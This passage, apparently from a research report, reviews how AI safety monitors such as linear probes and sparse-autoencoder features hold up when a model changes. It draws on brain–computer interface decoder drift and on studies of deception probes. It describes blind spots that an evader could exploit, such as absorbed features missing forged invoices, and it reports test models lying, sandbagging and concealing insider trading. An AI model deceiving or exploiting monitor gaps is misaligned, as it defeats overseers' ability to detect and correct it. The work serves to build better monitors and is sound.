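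A sufficiently flexible map might make any two days look alike, so Gallego and colleagues tested whether their method would also align activity that did not match. They distorted one day's activity non-linearly while keeping the average properties of the neurons, and the alignment became markedly worse. It was also worse for simulated neurons that responded to the recorded movements but were otherwise independent of one another. They could not rule out a linear change in the brain's own code, because the method would have corrected it along with the change of electrodes.

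Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, extended the approach to two people who imagined reaching movements over 1,106 and 871 days. Canonical correlation can also align neural activity from different animals that perform the same task, as *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reports for monkeys and mice. Two monkeys share no neurons, so a good alignment can't be evidence that particular neurons kept their roles.

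The method is hard to use in practice because it needs pairs of matching trials. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* notes that it has worked with highly stereotyped behaviour divided into distinct trials. Someone browsing the internet doesn't repeat the same reach to the same target, and making them do so would bring back the interruption the engineers wanted to avoid.

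### Using the way activity unfolds

Karpowicz and colleagues developed a method, NoMAD, that doesn't use pairs. They start with labelled data from one day, which they call Day 0. They train a recurrent neural network to reproduce the recorded activity, so that the network learns how one state of the population leads to the next. They then fit a linear decoder from the network's internal states to the monkey's movements.

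On a later day, they freeze the recurrent network and the decoder. They then train a small alignment network placed before both, along with the layers that connect the recurrent network to the recording channels. The training aims to give the internal states the same mean and covariance as on Day 0 and to keep the model predicting the neural activity recorded that day. The second goal makes the alignment depend on the network's dynamics, because a poor alignment would feed the frozen network sequences that it could not continue correctly.

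The researchers tested NoMAD on one monkey that pushed against a box with its wrist, in 20 sessions over 95 days, and on another that made reaching movements, in 12 sessions over 38 days. Each session served in turn as Day 0 for all the others. The methods they compared it with included Degenhart and colleagues' approach, which they called aligned factor analysis, and ADAN, which trains one neural network to transform new activity so that a second network cannot distinguish it from the old. They measured accuracy as R², the share of the variance in force or velocity that the decoder predicts. They counted a negative R², which means the decoder did worse than always guessing the average, as a failure.

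| Task and method | Median R², same day | Median R², other days | Failures | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist force, NoMAD | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0 of 380 | 209 days |
| Wrist force, ADAN | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0 of 380 | 77 days |
| Wrist force, aligned factor analysis | 0.75 | 0.59 | 51 of 380 | 45 days |
| Reaching, NoMAD | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0 of 132 | 58 days |
| Reaching, ADAN | 0.74 | 0.29 | 15 of 132 | 7 days |
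| Reaching, aligned factor analysis | 0.68 | 0.17 | 53 of 132 | 1 day |

The half-life is the time it takes the decoder's signal-to-noise ratio to halve, estimated from a fitted exponential curve. A decoder that read the channels directly, without alignment, failed on 223 of the 380 pairs of wrist sessions and 78 of the 132 pairs of reaching sessions.

NoMAD was already the most accurate method on the day of fitting, so its lead comes partly from a better readout and partly from better alignment. The older methods may also have been less accurate because this comparison used shorter time steps than their original tests. But neither the readout nor the time steps explain why ADAN fell from 0.74 to 0.29 on the reaching task, where NoMAD lost much less. All these results come from recordings, and no monkey used NoMAD to control anything. In live use, an animal would see the decoder's errors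 and change its behaviour in response.

### A fixed shape in a changing position

Each of these methods finds the low-dimensional space again on the new day and maps it back to the old coordinates, rather than reading a fixed subspace of the recorded activity. The engineers assume that the patterns of activity stay arranged the same way relative to one another, but not that this arrangement keeps its position among the neurons.

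When a matrix R realigns the new activations h, a linear monitor with weights w computes w·(Rh), which equals (Rᵀw)·h. In the 60° example, the weights (1, 0) become (0.5, 0.87). The frozen monitor therefore reads a new direction in the new activations, and only that direction's relation to the reference points stays the same.

Recordings from the surface of the human brain show the same distinction. In *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold enables long-term stable complex neuroprosthetic control*, Natraj, Seko and colleagues asked people to imagine simple movements. The distances between the activity patterns for different movements changed very little, while the location of the whole set of patterns drifted from day to day.

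This is evidence against the simplest way for a monitor to read a stable subspace, which is to choose k directions once and keep reading them. That would be closer to the unaligned decoders, which failed. Gallego and colleagues also decoded from each day's PCs without aligning them, and this worked much less well than decoding with alignment. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unaligned decoder, since PCs can swap order or change sign between days even if little else has changed, but it does show that reducing the number of dimensions isn't enough by itself.

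The engineers also worked in a low-dimensional space because their electrodes lose some neurons and gain others, so one day's channels have no exact counterparts the next day. But an updated language model usually has the same number of coordinates as before, and running the same texts through both versions gives exact pairs of activations, so alignment doesn't require stable channels or repeated reaches. Orthogonal alignment and canonical correlation may therefore be easier to apply to a language model than to the brain, and label-free realignment of monitors builds on this advantage.

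### Recalibrating while the device is in use

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran the longest live test among these studies, using a different approach, in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. Their participant, T5, was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and 192 recording channels in his motor cortex. The team first examined 73 sessions from five years of his earlier use and found the same two kinds of change as in the two-dimensional example. Some changes shifted the channels' average activity, and in one session, correcting the averages raised an old decoder's R² from −0.21 to 0.23. Other changes affected what the channels responded to, and the correction did not help with those. In another session, the old decoder's R² stayed at about zero, while a new decoder reached 0.53.

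The second kind of change was large. Decoders fitted one or two weeks apart typically differed in direction by 71°, compared with 41° for two decoders from the same session. Directions in Tsatsos's language models turned by at most 35°, though the brain figures include more estimation noise.

Wilson and colleagues' method, PRI-T, infers where the user wanted to move the cursor, without altering the neural activity. If the cursor moves unsteadily but persistently towards one corner, the target is probably there. A hidden Markov model, which estimates a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations, assigns a probability to each possible target at each moment. PRI-T then refits the decoder using the likely targets as labels, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

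T5 used PRI-T over 28 days without supervised recalibration after the first day. The researchers alternated it with a factor-analysis stabilizer and with a fixed decoder whose averages they kept up to date. PRI-T gave the best control for most of that time, and in the second week its output correlated 81% better with the intended movement than the stabilizer's. On the last day the two were about equal in a test without live control. By then the fixed decoder had partly recovered too, averaging 3.6 seconds per target, down from 6.8 two weeks earlier. This was presumably because T5's neural activity had moved back towards its original pattern.

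T5 was performing a research task during these sessions. To study everyday use, Wilson and colleagues analysed recordings from a second man as he wrote emails, browsed the web and read e-books. With more data, decoders refitted on that activity came closer to the performance of supervised decoders but did not match it.

PRI-T depends on a person who sees the cursor go off course and steers it back. These corrections reveal the intended target even when the decoder is poor. On recorded data, where the person could not correct the cursor, PRI-T failed on large changes, as the alignment methods did. A monitor for deception has no equivalent source of labels, because nothing in a conversation corrects a wrong score. Refitting the monitor on its own confident scores could train it to repeat its mistakes.

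### When alignment fails

If nobody knows which new point corresponds to which old one, a symmetrical pattern can be aligned in several ways. Suppose the two-dimensional example has four reference points, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Four rotations restore the pattern perfectly, but only one returns the harmful mean to (2, 0). Two others put it on the second axis, where the monitor catches 2.3% of harmful cases, and the last puts it at (−2, 0), where the monitor catches almost none. Wilson and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity is why the stabilizer failed on large changes in T5's recordings. Movements in all directions produce a roughly circular pattern of activity, and few stable channels remained to fix its orientation.

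Dividing a large change into small daily ones helps, but errors accumulate. Wilson and colleagues simulated 60 days of use, combining the rotations from each day to the next. This worked far better than aligning to the first day in a single step, but reaching a target still took about twice as long as with supervised recalibration. Each rotation added a small error that later ones could not remove, however much data they had. Karpowicz and colleagues likewise got better results by aligning every session directly to Day 0.

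Methods that match whole distributions can treat a change in what people do as a change in the code. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment*, describe this problem for interfaces that record from the scalp, where standard alignment goes wrong when the mix of intended actions changes. The problem would be severe for a monitor. Suppose half the examples in the two-dimensional case were harmful at first, which put the overall mean at 1 on the first axis, and only 1% of the new traffic is harmful, which puts the new mean at 0.02. Matching the means would move every activation up by 0.98. A typical benign case would then be just below the threshold, and the monitor would flag about 48% of benign traffic even though the model had not changed.

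No rotation or linear map can help if the shape itself has changed, as it did for odours in the piriform cortex. Karpowicz and colleagues expect similar trouble when a user learns new skills. They note that these methods have so far been tested on one behaviour at a time. We don't yet know whether a single map would work for several behaviours.

*Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) detects such trouble without labels by measuring how far the distribution of recent neural activity has moved from its distribution when the decoder worked well. This measure correlated with how well people controlled a cursor (0.93 and 0.72) and could signal when to recalibrate. In an AI safety monitor, the same measure would also rise with harmless changes in traffic, unless the operator computed it on a fixed set of texts.

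With fixed texts, the operator can also learn from how well the alignment fits, provided that the map isn't too flexible. Suppose that an update shrinks the second axis of the two-dimensional activations to a fifth of its length and then rotates them by 60°. The reference points are now at (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.17, 0.1). An unrestricted linear map can return both points exactly to their old positions, but it has to stretch one direction fivefold, which amplifies any noise in that direction by the same factor. The best rotation leaves the second point 0.8 short of its old position, so the operator can see that the update did more than rotate the activations.

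## Using single features as monitors

An SAE gives someone building a monitor for a language model a catalogue of named patterns to choose from, which the engineers of brain–computer interfaces did not have. Whether SAE features make good monitors depends on how accurately they classify and how long they keep their meaning.

### From a dictionary to a monitor

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the features back together to approximate the original activation:

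z_i = σ(e_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = Σ_i z_i d_i + c

Feature i therefore has one direction that the encoder reads, e_i, and another that the decoder adds back, d_i. The function σ sets low values to zero, so only a small share of features are active on any one token.

The simplest monitor reads one feature and raises an alert when the feature's activation z_i passes a threshold. This is almost a linear probe with weights e_i, except that the designer needs labels only to choose the feature and set the threshold. With most kinds of SAE, the monitor computes one dot product per token, as a linear probe does. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero, so the monitor has to compute every feature's activation to determine whether its own feature is among those kept.

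If no single feature covers the property, the designer can fit a sparse probe on several. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) ranked features by how much their average activity differed between positive and negative examples. They kept the top k, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The score is Σ v_i z_i + b, where the sum runs over the chosen features, z_i is a feature's activity, v_i is its weight and b is a constant.

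A sparse probe already reads a small subspace, spanned by its k encoder directions. A language model writes labels for these directions, while principal components have no labels until someone inspects them. The readout is not quite linear in h, because a feature adds nothing to the sum when its activity is zero.

A feature's label can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A designer should therefore choose features by how well they classify examples and treat the label as a guess.

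### Accuracy against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help most where learning from examples is hard, since a feature is supposed to be a ready-made concept. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran most of their tests on the open model Gemma-2-9B. They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the labels at random. For eight tasks they also changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them.

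The researchers compared SAE probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods. With so many methods and tasks, SAE probes were bound to win sometimes by luck, so they imitated a practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options did not improve results on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse on average. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression, both with flipped labels and with changed prompts.

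Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had initially used only the last token. When they switched to this method on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes use the whole prompt too.

In one of the changed tasks, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase, a limitation that its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate.

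A single feature did better than a full probe on a dataset of sentences that annotators had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the label for about a quarter of them. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, one feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a 128-feature probe, which was much more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations. This is probably because a monitor that fits only a scale and an offset cannot learn the annotators' mistakes. SAE probes had no such advantage when labels were flipped at random, perhaps because random errors, unlike consistent ones, average out.

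### Harmful intent, and what a poor result means

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested features on a task closer to that of a real safety monitor. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some training prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The test prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some test prompts only looked harmful, because an added instruction asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for the words in a dangerous request.

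A linear probe on the raw activations h was almost perfect even on the new prompts. The best single feature did worse, though it came close in some cases after the team trained the SAE further on chat conversations. Sparse probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but generalized less well to new ones than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had expected. Probes fitted to the SAE's reconstruction ĥ did slightly worse than probes fitted to h, because the reconstruction loses some information. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues also found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deception.

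The features did help to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before fitting any probe, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a set of human and AI-written texts, where a feature for full stops reached an AUROC of 0.82. They could also find the flaw without an SAE, by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe gave the highest scores.

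Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's conclusion about SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a sparse probe on those concepts might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. In Marks's view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs, and a fairer test would let a person choose the classifier's features based on their meanings. A member of the team replied that a result close to the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

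The two sides disagree more about what caused the poor result than about what it means in practice. Under either explanation, someone who has good labels and needs to detect harmful intent would choose the linear probe.

### Two mixed results

Ordinary probes can also fail on new data, sometimes where a feature succeeds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that show whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. They chose features and fitted linear probes using 2,000 questions about short passages. On questions of the same kind, the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%.

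On other kinds of question, whether single features or the linear probe did better depended on the dataset. Some features matched the linear probe on a second set of passages, and both methods recognised equations with an undefined variable. Features did badly on yes-or-no questions, but a few did well on questions about real and invented celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. Combining features raised accuracy on the original kind of question but did not beat the best single feature on the others.

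For several of the new datasets, the SAE contained a good feature, but not the one the researchers had chosen using the original questions. A designer would have needed labelled examples of the new kind to find it, and could also have used those examples to fit a better linear probe.

The most favourable result comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the result. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the engineers could train the monitors only on synthetic messages. On real messages, SAE probes lost much less recall than probes on raw activations, and probes that used attention to combine tokens fell in between. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe.

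This supports using an SAE to prepare data more than it supports using single features, because the classifier took the activity of all 32,768 features as input. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task marked exact boundaries equally well and was better at finding at least half of each item. Goodfire also reports that the probe reached an F1 score of 96% (a measure that combines precision and recall), compared with 51% when the engineers prompted the same model to do the task. That comparison favours probes in general, but it doesn't show whether SAE probes are better than ordinary ones.

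The result surprised Goodfire's researchers, who suggest several explanations. The gap between synthetic and real messages may have been wider than in earlier tests. Their dictionary was only eight times as wide as the activation, while most earlier ones were 32 times as wide, so it may have divided concepts less finely. They also classified single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese, though the ordinary probes did better on English alone.

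The monitor reads the activations of a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message alongside the main agent. Updating the agent therefore cannot make the monitor outdated. This setup would be less useful for detecting deception, because the separate model receives only the text, not the activations of the model that might be deceiving.

### Holes in a feature's recall

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) explain why a feature with a convincing label can miss obvious cases. They studied features for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. A larger or sparser dictionary often divides one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. One SAE had separate features for words beginning with a lowercase l and words beginning with a capital L. A monitor can handle this kind of split by reading both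 features.

Absorption is harder to notice. One feature was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A feature specific to "short" was active instead and had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. It overlapped with that direction only a fifth as much as the main feature did, but it was five times as active, so it contributed about as much. When the researchers removed the overlapping part, the specific feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of "short".

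SAEs learn to do this because their training rewards them for using as little activity as possible. Suppose that a general concept has direction f₀ and a specific one f₁, both of length one and at right angles, and that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. When both are present, the activation is f₀ + f₁. Two separate features reproduce it with an activity of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature with direction (f₀ + f₁)/√2 reproduces it just as well with an activity of √2, about 1.41. To get that saving, the encoder must keep the general feature silent, which it can do by reading f₀ − f₁:

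(f₀ − f₁)·f₀ = 1, but (f₀ − f₁)·(f₀ + f₁) = 0

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small simulation. The general concept was present in 25% of the inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The trained SAE's general feature did not activate when the specific concept was present. A monitor that read this feature would miss every input containing the specific concept and no others, for a recall of 80%.

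Such misses are more dangerous than random ones. A deception feature might not activate on forged invoices because the SAE also has a feature for forged invoices. A test set without forged invoices would not reveal this gap, and anyone trying to evade the monitor could exploit it repeatedly.

The activation still contains the information. In the simulation, the general feature's decoder direction was still f₀, and the dot product of f₀ with f₀ + f₁ is 1. Reading that direction directly from h would therefore catch the cases the encoder misses. In a real model the directions are not at right angles, so this would also pick up activity from other features. A linear probe fitted on examples of both kinds can find a compromise, which may be why no SAE feature matched the linear probes at recognising first letters.

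Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Absorption was more common in wide and sparse SAEs. SAEs that allowed few active features tended to produce first-letter features with few false alarms and many misses, and SAEs that allowed many did the reverse. Smith and colleagues report that a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has reduced absorption substantially.

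### A new dictionary from every training run

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small model, Pythia 160M. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired the features of the two SAEs. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine training runs on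 Pythia, about 35% of the features in one run had no counterpart in any of the others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test was easier, since only the decoder directions had to match. The type of SAE mattered a great deal:

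| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Reappear almost never | Reappear almost always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |

The features that rarely reappeared mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Switching them off had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many of them as stable features. A broad concept such as harmful intent is therefore more likely to have a stable feature than these overall percentages suggest, although Paulo and Belrose found meaningful features among those that appeared only once.

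Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs span much the same subspace. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

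This seems to support reading subspaces instead of features, but the subspace that the unstable features share spans about 60% of the activation space's dimensions, by the paper's measure. A monitor that read so many dimensions would barely be selective. The finding explains why features vary from run to run, but it doesn't identify a small subspace that a monitor could use.

A monitor may work just as well with a different dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on little data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, but the accuracy of the best single feature for a given concept hardly changed. A retrained SAE will probably contain a suitable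 feature, but the operator has to find it with labelled examples and set a new threshold.

This instability is a property of the SAE's dictionary rather than drift, so an operator who keeps the same SAE never encounters it. Refitting disturbs linear probes less. Heindrich and colleagues found that linear probes trained from different random seeds pointed in very similar directions.

### When the model changes and the dictionary does not

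Researchers have to hold the SAE fixed to measure the effect of a change in the model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) ran the same texts through Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding its weights to fewer bits, and applied the same SAE each time. A feature counted as surviving if its activity in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Features that survive | Features with correlation below 0.5 |
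|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% |

Ordinary quality checks can miss this damage. At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, even though almost a fifth of its features had fallen below the threshold. Features with strong peak activity were much more likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest.

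These figures don't measure how much accuracy a monitor would lose. A feature with a correlation of 0.8 may still separate harmful from harmless requests quite well, and more careful quantization than Duan's simple rounding may do less damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found that quantization had little effect on linear probes, but it measured detection rather than correlation, so the two results don't show that features are more fragile than probes.

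Removing weights from a model may also make single-feature monitors less reliable. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), an SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the original model and 2.4% after Wanda, a pruning method, removed half the weights. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the figure to 7.7% and cut the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. A monitor that relies on one feature becoming active could then miss cases even though the SAE's reconstruction is still fairly good.

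Fine-tuning changes feature activities more than it changes the underlying activations. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and used the original SAE throughout. After training on a logical reasoning task, activations at a late layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, while feature activities had a similarity of only 0.557. After training to refuse harmful requests, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707.

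The contrast arises partly because cosine similarity makes the change in activations look small. Two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.96 differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28. So the activations had moved by more than a quarter of their length, enough to switch many features between active and silent. The average over all features also doesn't show what happened to the few that a monitor might read.

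Two other results are more reassuring. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which refines many words of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. An SAE trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as an SAE trained for that version, except at the deepest layer. Chopra also found the largest changes at the latest of three layers, so an operator who expects to fine-tune is probably safer monitoring a feature from an early or middle layer.

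### When one feature is enough

With good labels, a linear probe is a better default than a single feature. The case for a feature is strongest when the designer cannot collect labels that isolate the property. For instance, every example of a model telling users what they want to hear might also show it being polite. A probe fitted on such data could learn to detect politeness instead, while someone who understands the features could pick the right one or exclude the wrong one. Marks expects much of the value of interpretability to come from such cases. One participant in the same discussion doubted that they arise often, since the effort of interpreting a model could go into collecting better data.

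A single feature is also reasonable for a narrow and concrete property, such as mentions of a particular substance, if the feature is strongly active and reappears when someone retrains the SAE. A plausible label is not enough, because automatic labelling produced convincing descriptions even for features from SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The designer should test the feature on each specific form of the property, in every language the monitor will process, and on the model at the numerical precision that users will get.

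Designers can also use a feature alongside a linear probe, and the feature's name may help a reviewer understand an alert. If each monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, flagging every input that either one flags gives a combined rate of at most 2%. The extra false alarms are worth accepting only if the feature catches cases the probe misses, which designers can measure on the same test set.

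## Choosing how many dimensions to read, and which

When a linear probe misses a case of deception, one direction may be too few, or the labelled examples may have led the fitting procedure to the wrong direction. The test score looks the same in both cases, but the first problem is fixed by reading more dimensions and the second by better training data. The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues is a good starting point for telling them apart, because later studies repeated its method on other models and other kinds of deception.

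### A deception probe and its first tests

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, fitted their probe to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using a recipe that later studies copied. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, the researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then feed it a simple factual statement as if it were the model's own reply, so the training data contain no realistic deception. The statement is the same under both instructions, so the probe has to learn from the activations which instruction the model was given. The recipe also drops the last five tokens of each statement. The probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the sentence true or false, which should push it to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement is true.

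The test cases were much richer. In some, the model played a role that gave it a reason to lie. In others, it acted as a stock trader that could hide its use of inside information, or it sandbagged (deliberately did badly on a test). The probe's AUROC on these cases was always at least 0.96. One direction, fitted to a contrast between two instructions, was enough to detect several kinds of deception absent from its training data.

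### Where the same recipe failed

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game where the model was told to lie, but only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it knows. Honest answers there tended to score as more deceptive than lies. Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than the model Apollo used, which may explain some of the gap from Apollo's results.

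One direction was nearly always enough for a single dataset when the training examples came from that dataset, so a lack of dimensions was not the problem. When the researchers trained a linear probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

The team trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token to find out which of these choices mattered. The instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK questions from 0.374 to 0.697, and one about concealment raised it on sandbagging from 0.518 to 0.657. These gains are large, but both probes are still too weak to use.

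Knowing the type of deception in advance helps, though not reliably. On artificial test sets, one for each type, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only eight. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85, and all 16 probes fell into about four groups, so a monitor that covers every type might need only a few directions.

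The original probe also raised false alarms on fiction. In another case, the model played a spokesperson for Boeing and had to say whether the company had known about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies scored the same answer as honest.

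Transfer can be even worse when the training data come from a single kind of scenario. The LessWrong post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* tests probes on five open models with one to nine billion parameters. The author first reproduced nine of Apollo's published AUROC values exactly from the released scores, then trained a probe on each of three Apollo datasets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset.

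Some of these probes were consistently wrong rather than uninformative. Those trained on role-playing had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models. Reversing the sign of their scores would have raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but nobody can tell that the sign needs reversing without labelled examples of sandbagging.

The post's results are weaker evidence about Apollo's own probe. The small models processed responses that the 70B model had written, so their activations came from processing deceptive text rather than producing it. The datasets also differ in format, since the role-playing data are free dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe separated the sandbagging examples almost perfectly, which suggests that the probes had picked up some incidental detail of the format.

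In deployment, a model that deceives usually does so without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The spontaneous cases came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to fabricate or omit information. For each kind of deception, Luikham subtracted the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. The resulting directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The spontaneous and instructed directions therefore overlapped only partly, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°.

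Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. This could be because spontaneous deception produces a subtler signal, or because its noisier labels kept the probe from relying on incidental features of the setting. Probes that also classified the type of deception did much worse. Those trained on instructed cases correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Designers who can collect spontaneous cases should therefore train on some of them rather than save them all for testing.

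### What principal components can show

A direct way to ask how many dimensions deception needs is to give a probe a few principal components and add more until it works. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this with four sizes of Gemma 3. The deceptive examples came from system prompts that told the model to answer falsely. With one component the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80. A summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes gives the figures for larger numbers:

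| Components available | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All dimensions | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Kumar concludes that deception is not a single linear direction, but the table cannot establish this. Its last row is an ordinary linear probe, which reads exactly one direction and still reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. The probes with five or ten components also read a single direction each, but that direction is restricted to combinations of those components.

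A change to the two-dimensional example shows how a probe can need two principal components available even though it reads only one direction. Suppose that half the cases are harmful and that the topic of conversation now spreads all activations along the second axis, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 0.5. The variance is 9 along the second axis but only 1.25 along the first, where 0.25 is noise and 1 comes from the distance between the groups. The top principal component is therefore the second axis, which carries no information about harm, and a probe restricted to it has an AUROC of 0.5. With both components available, the probe uses only the first axis and has an AUROC of 0.998.

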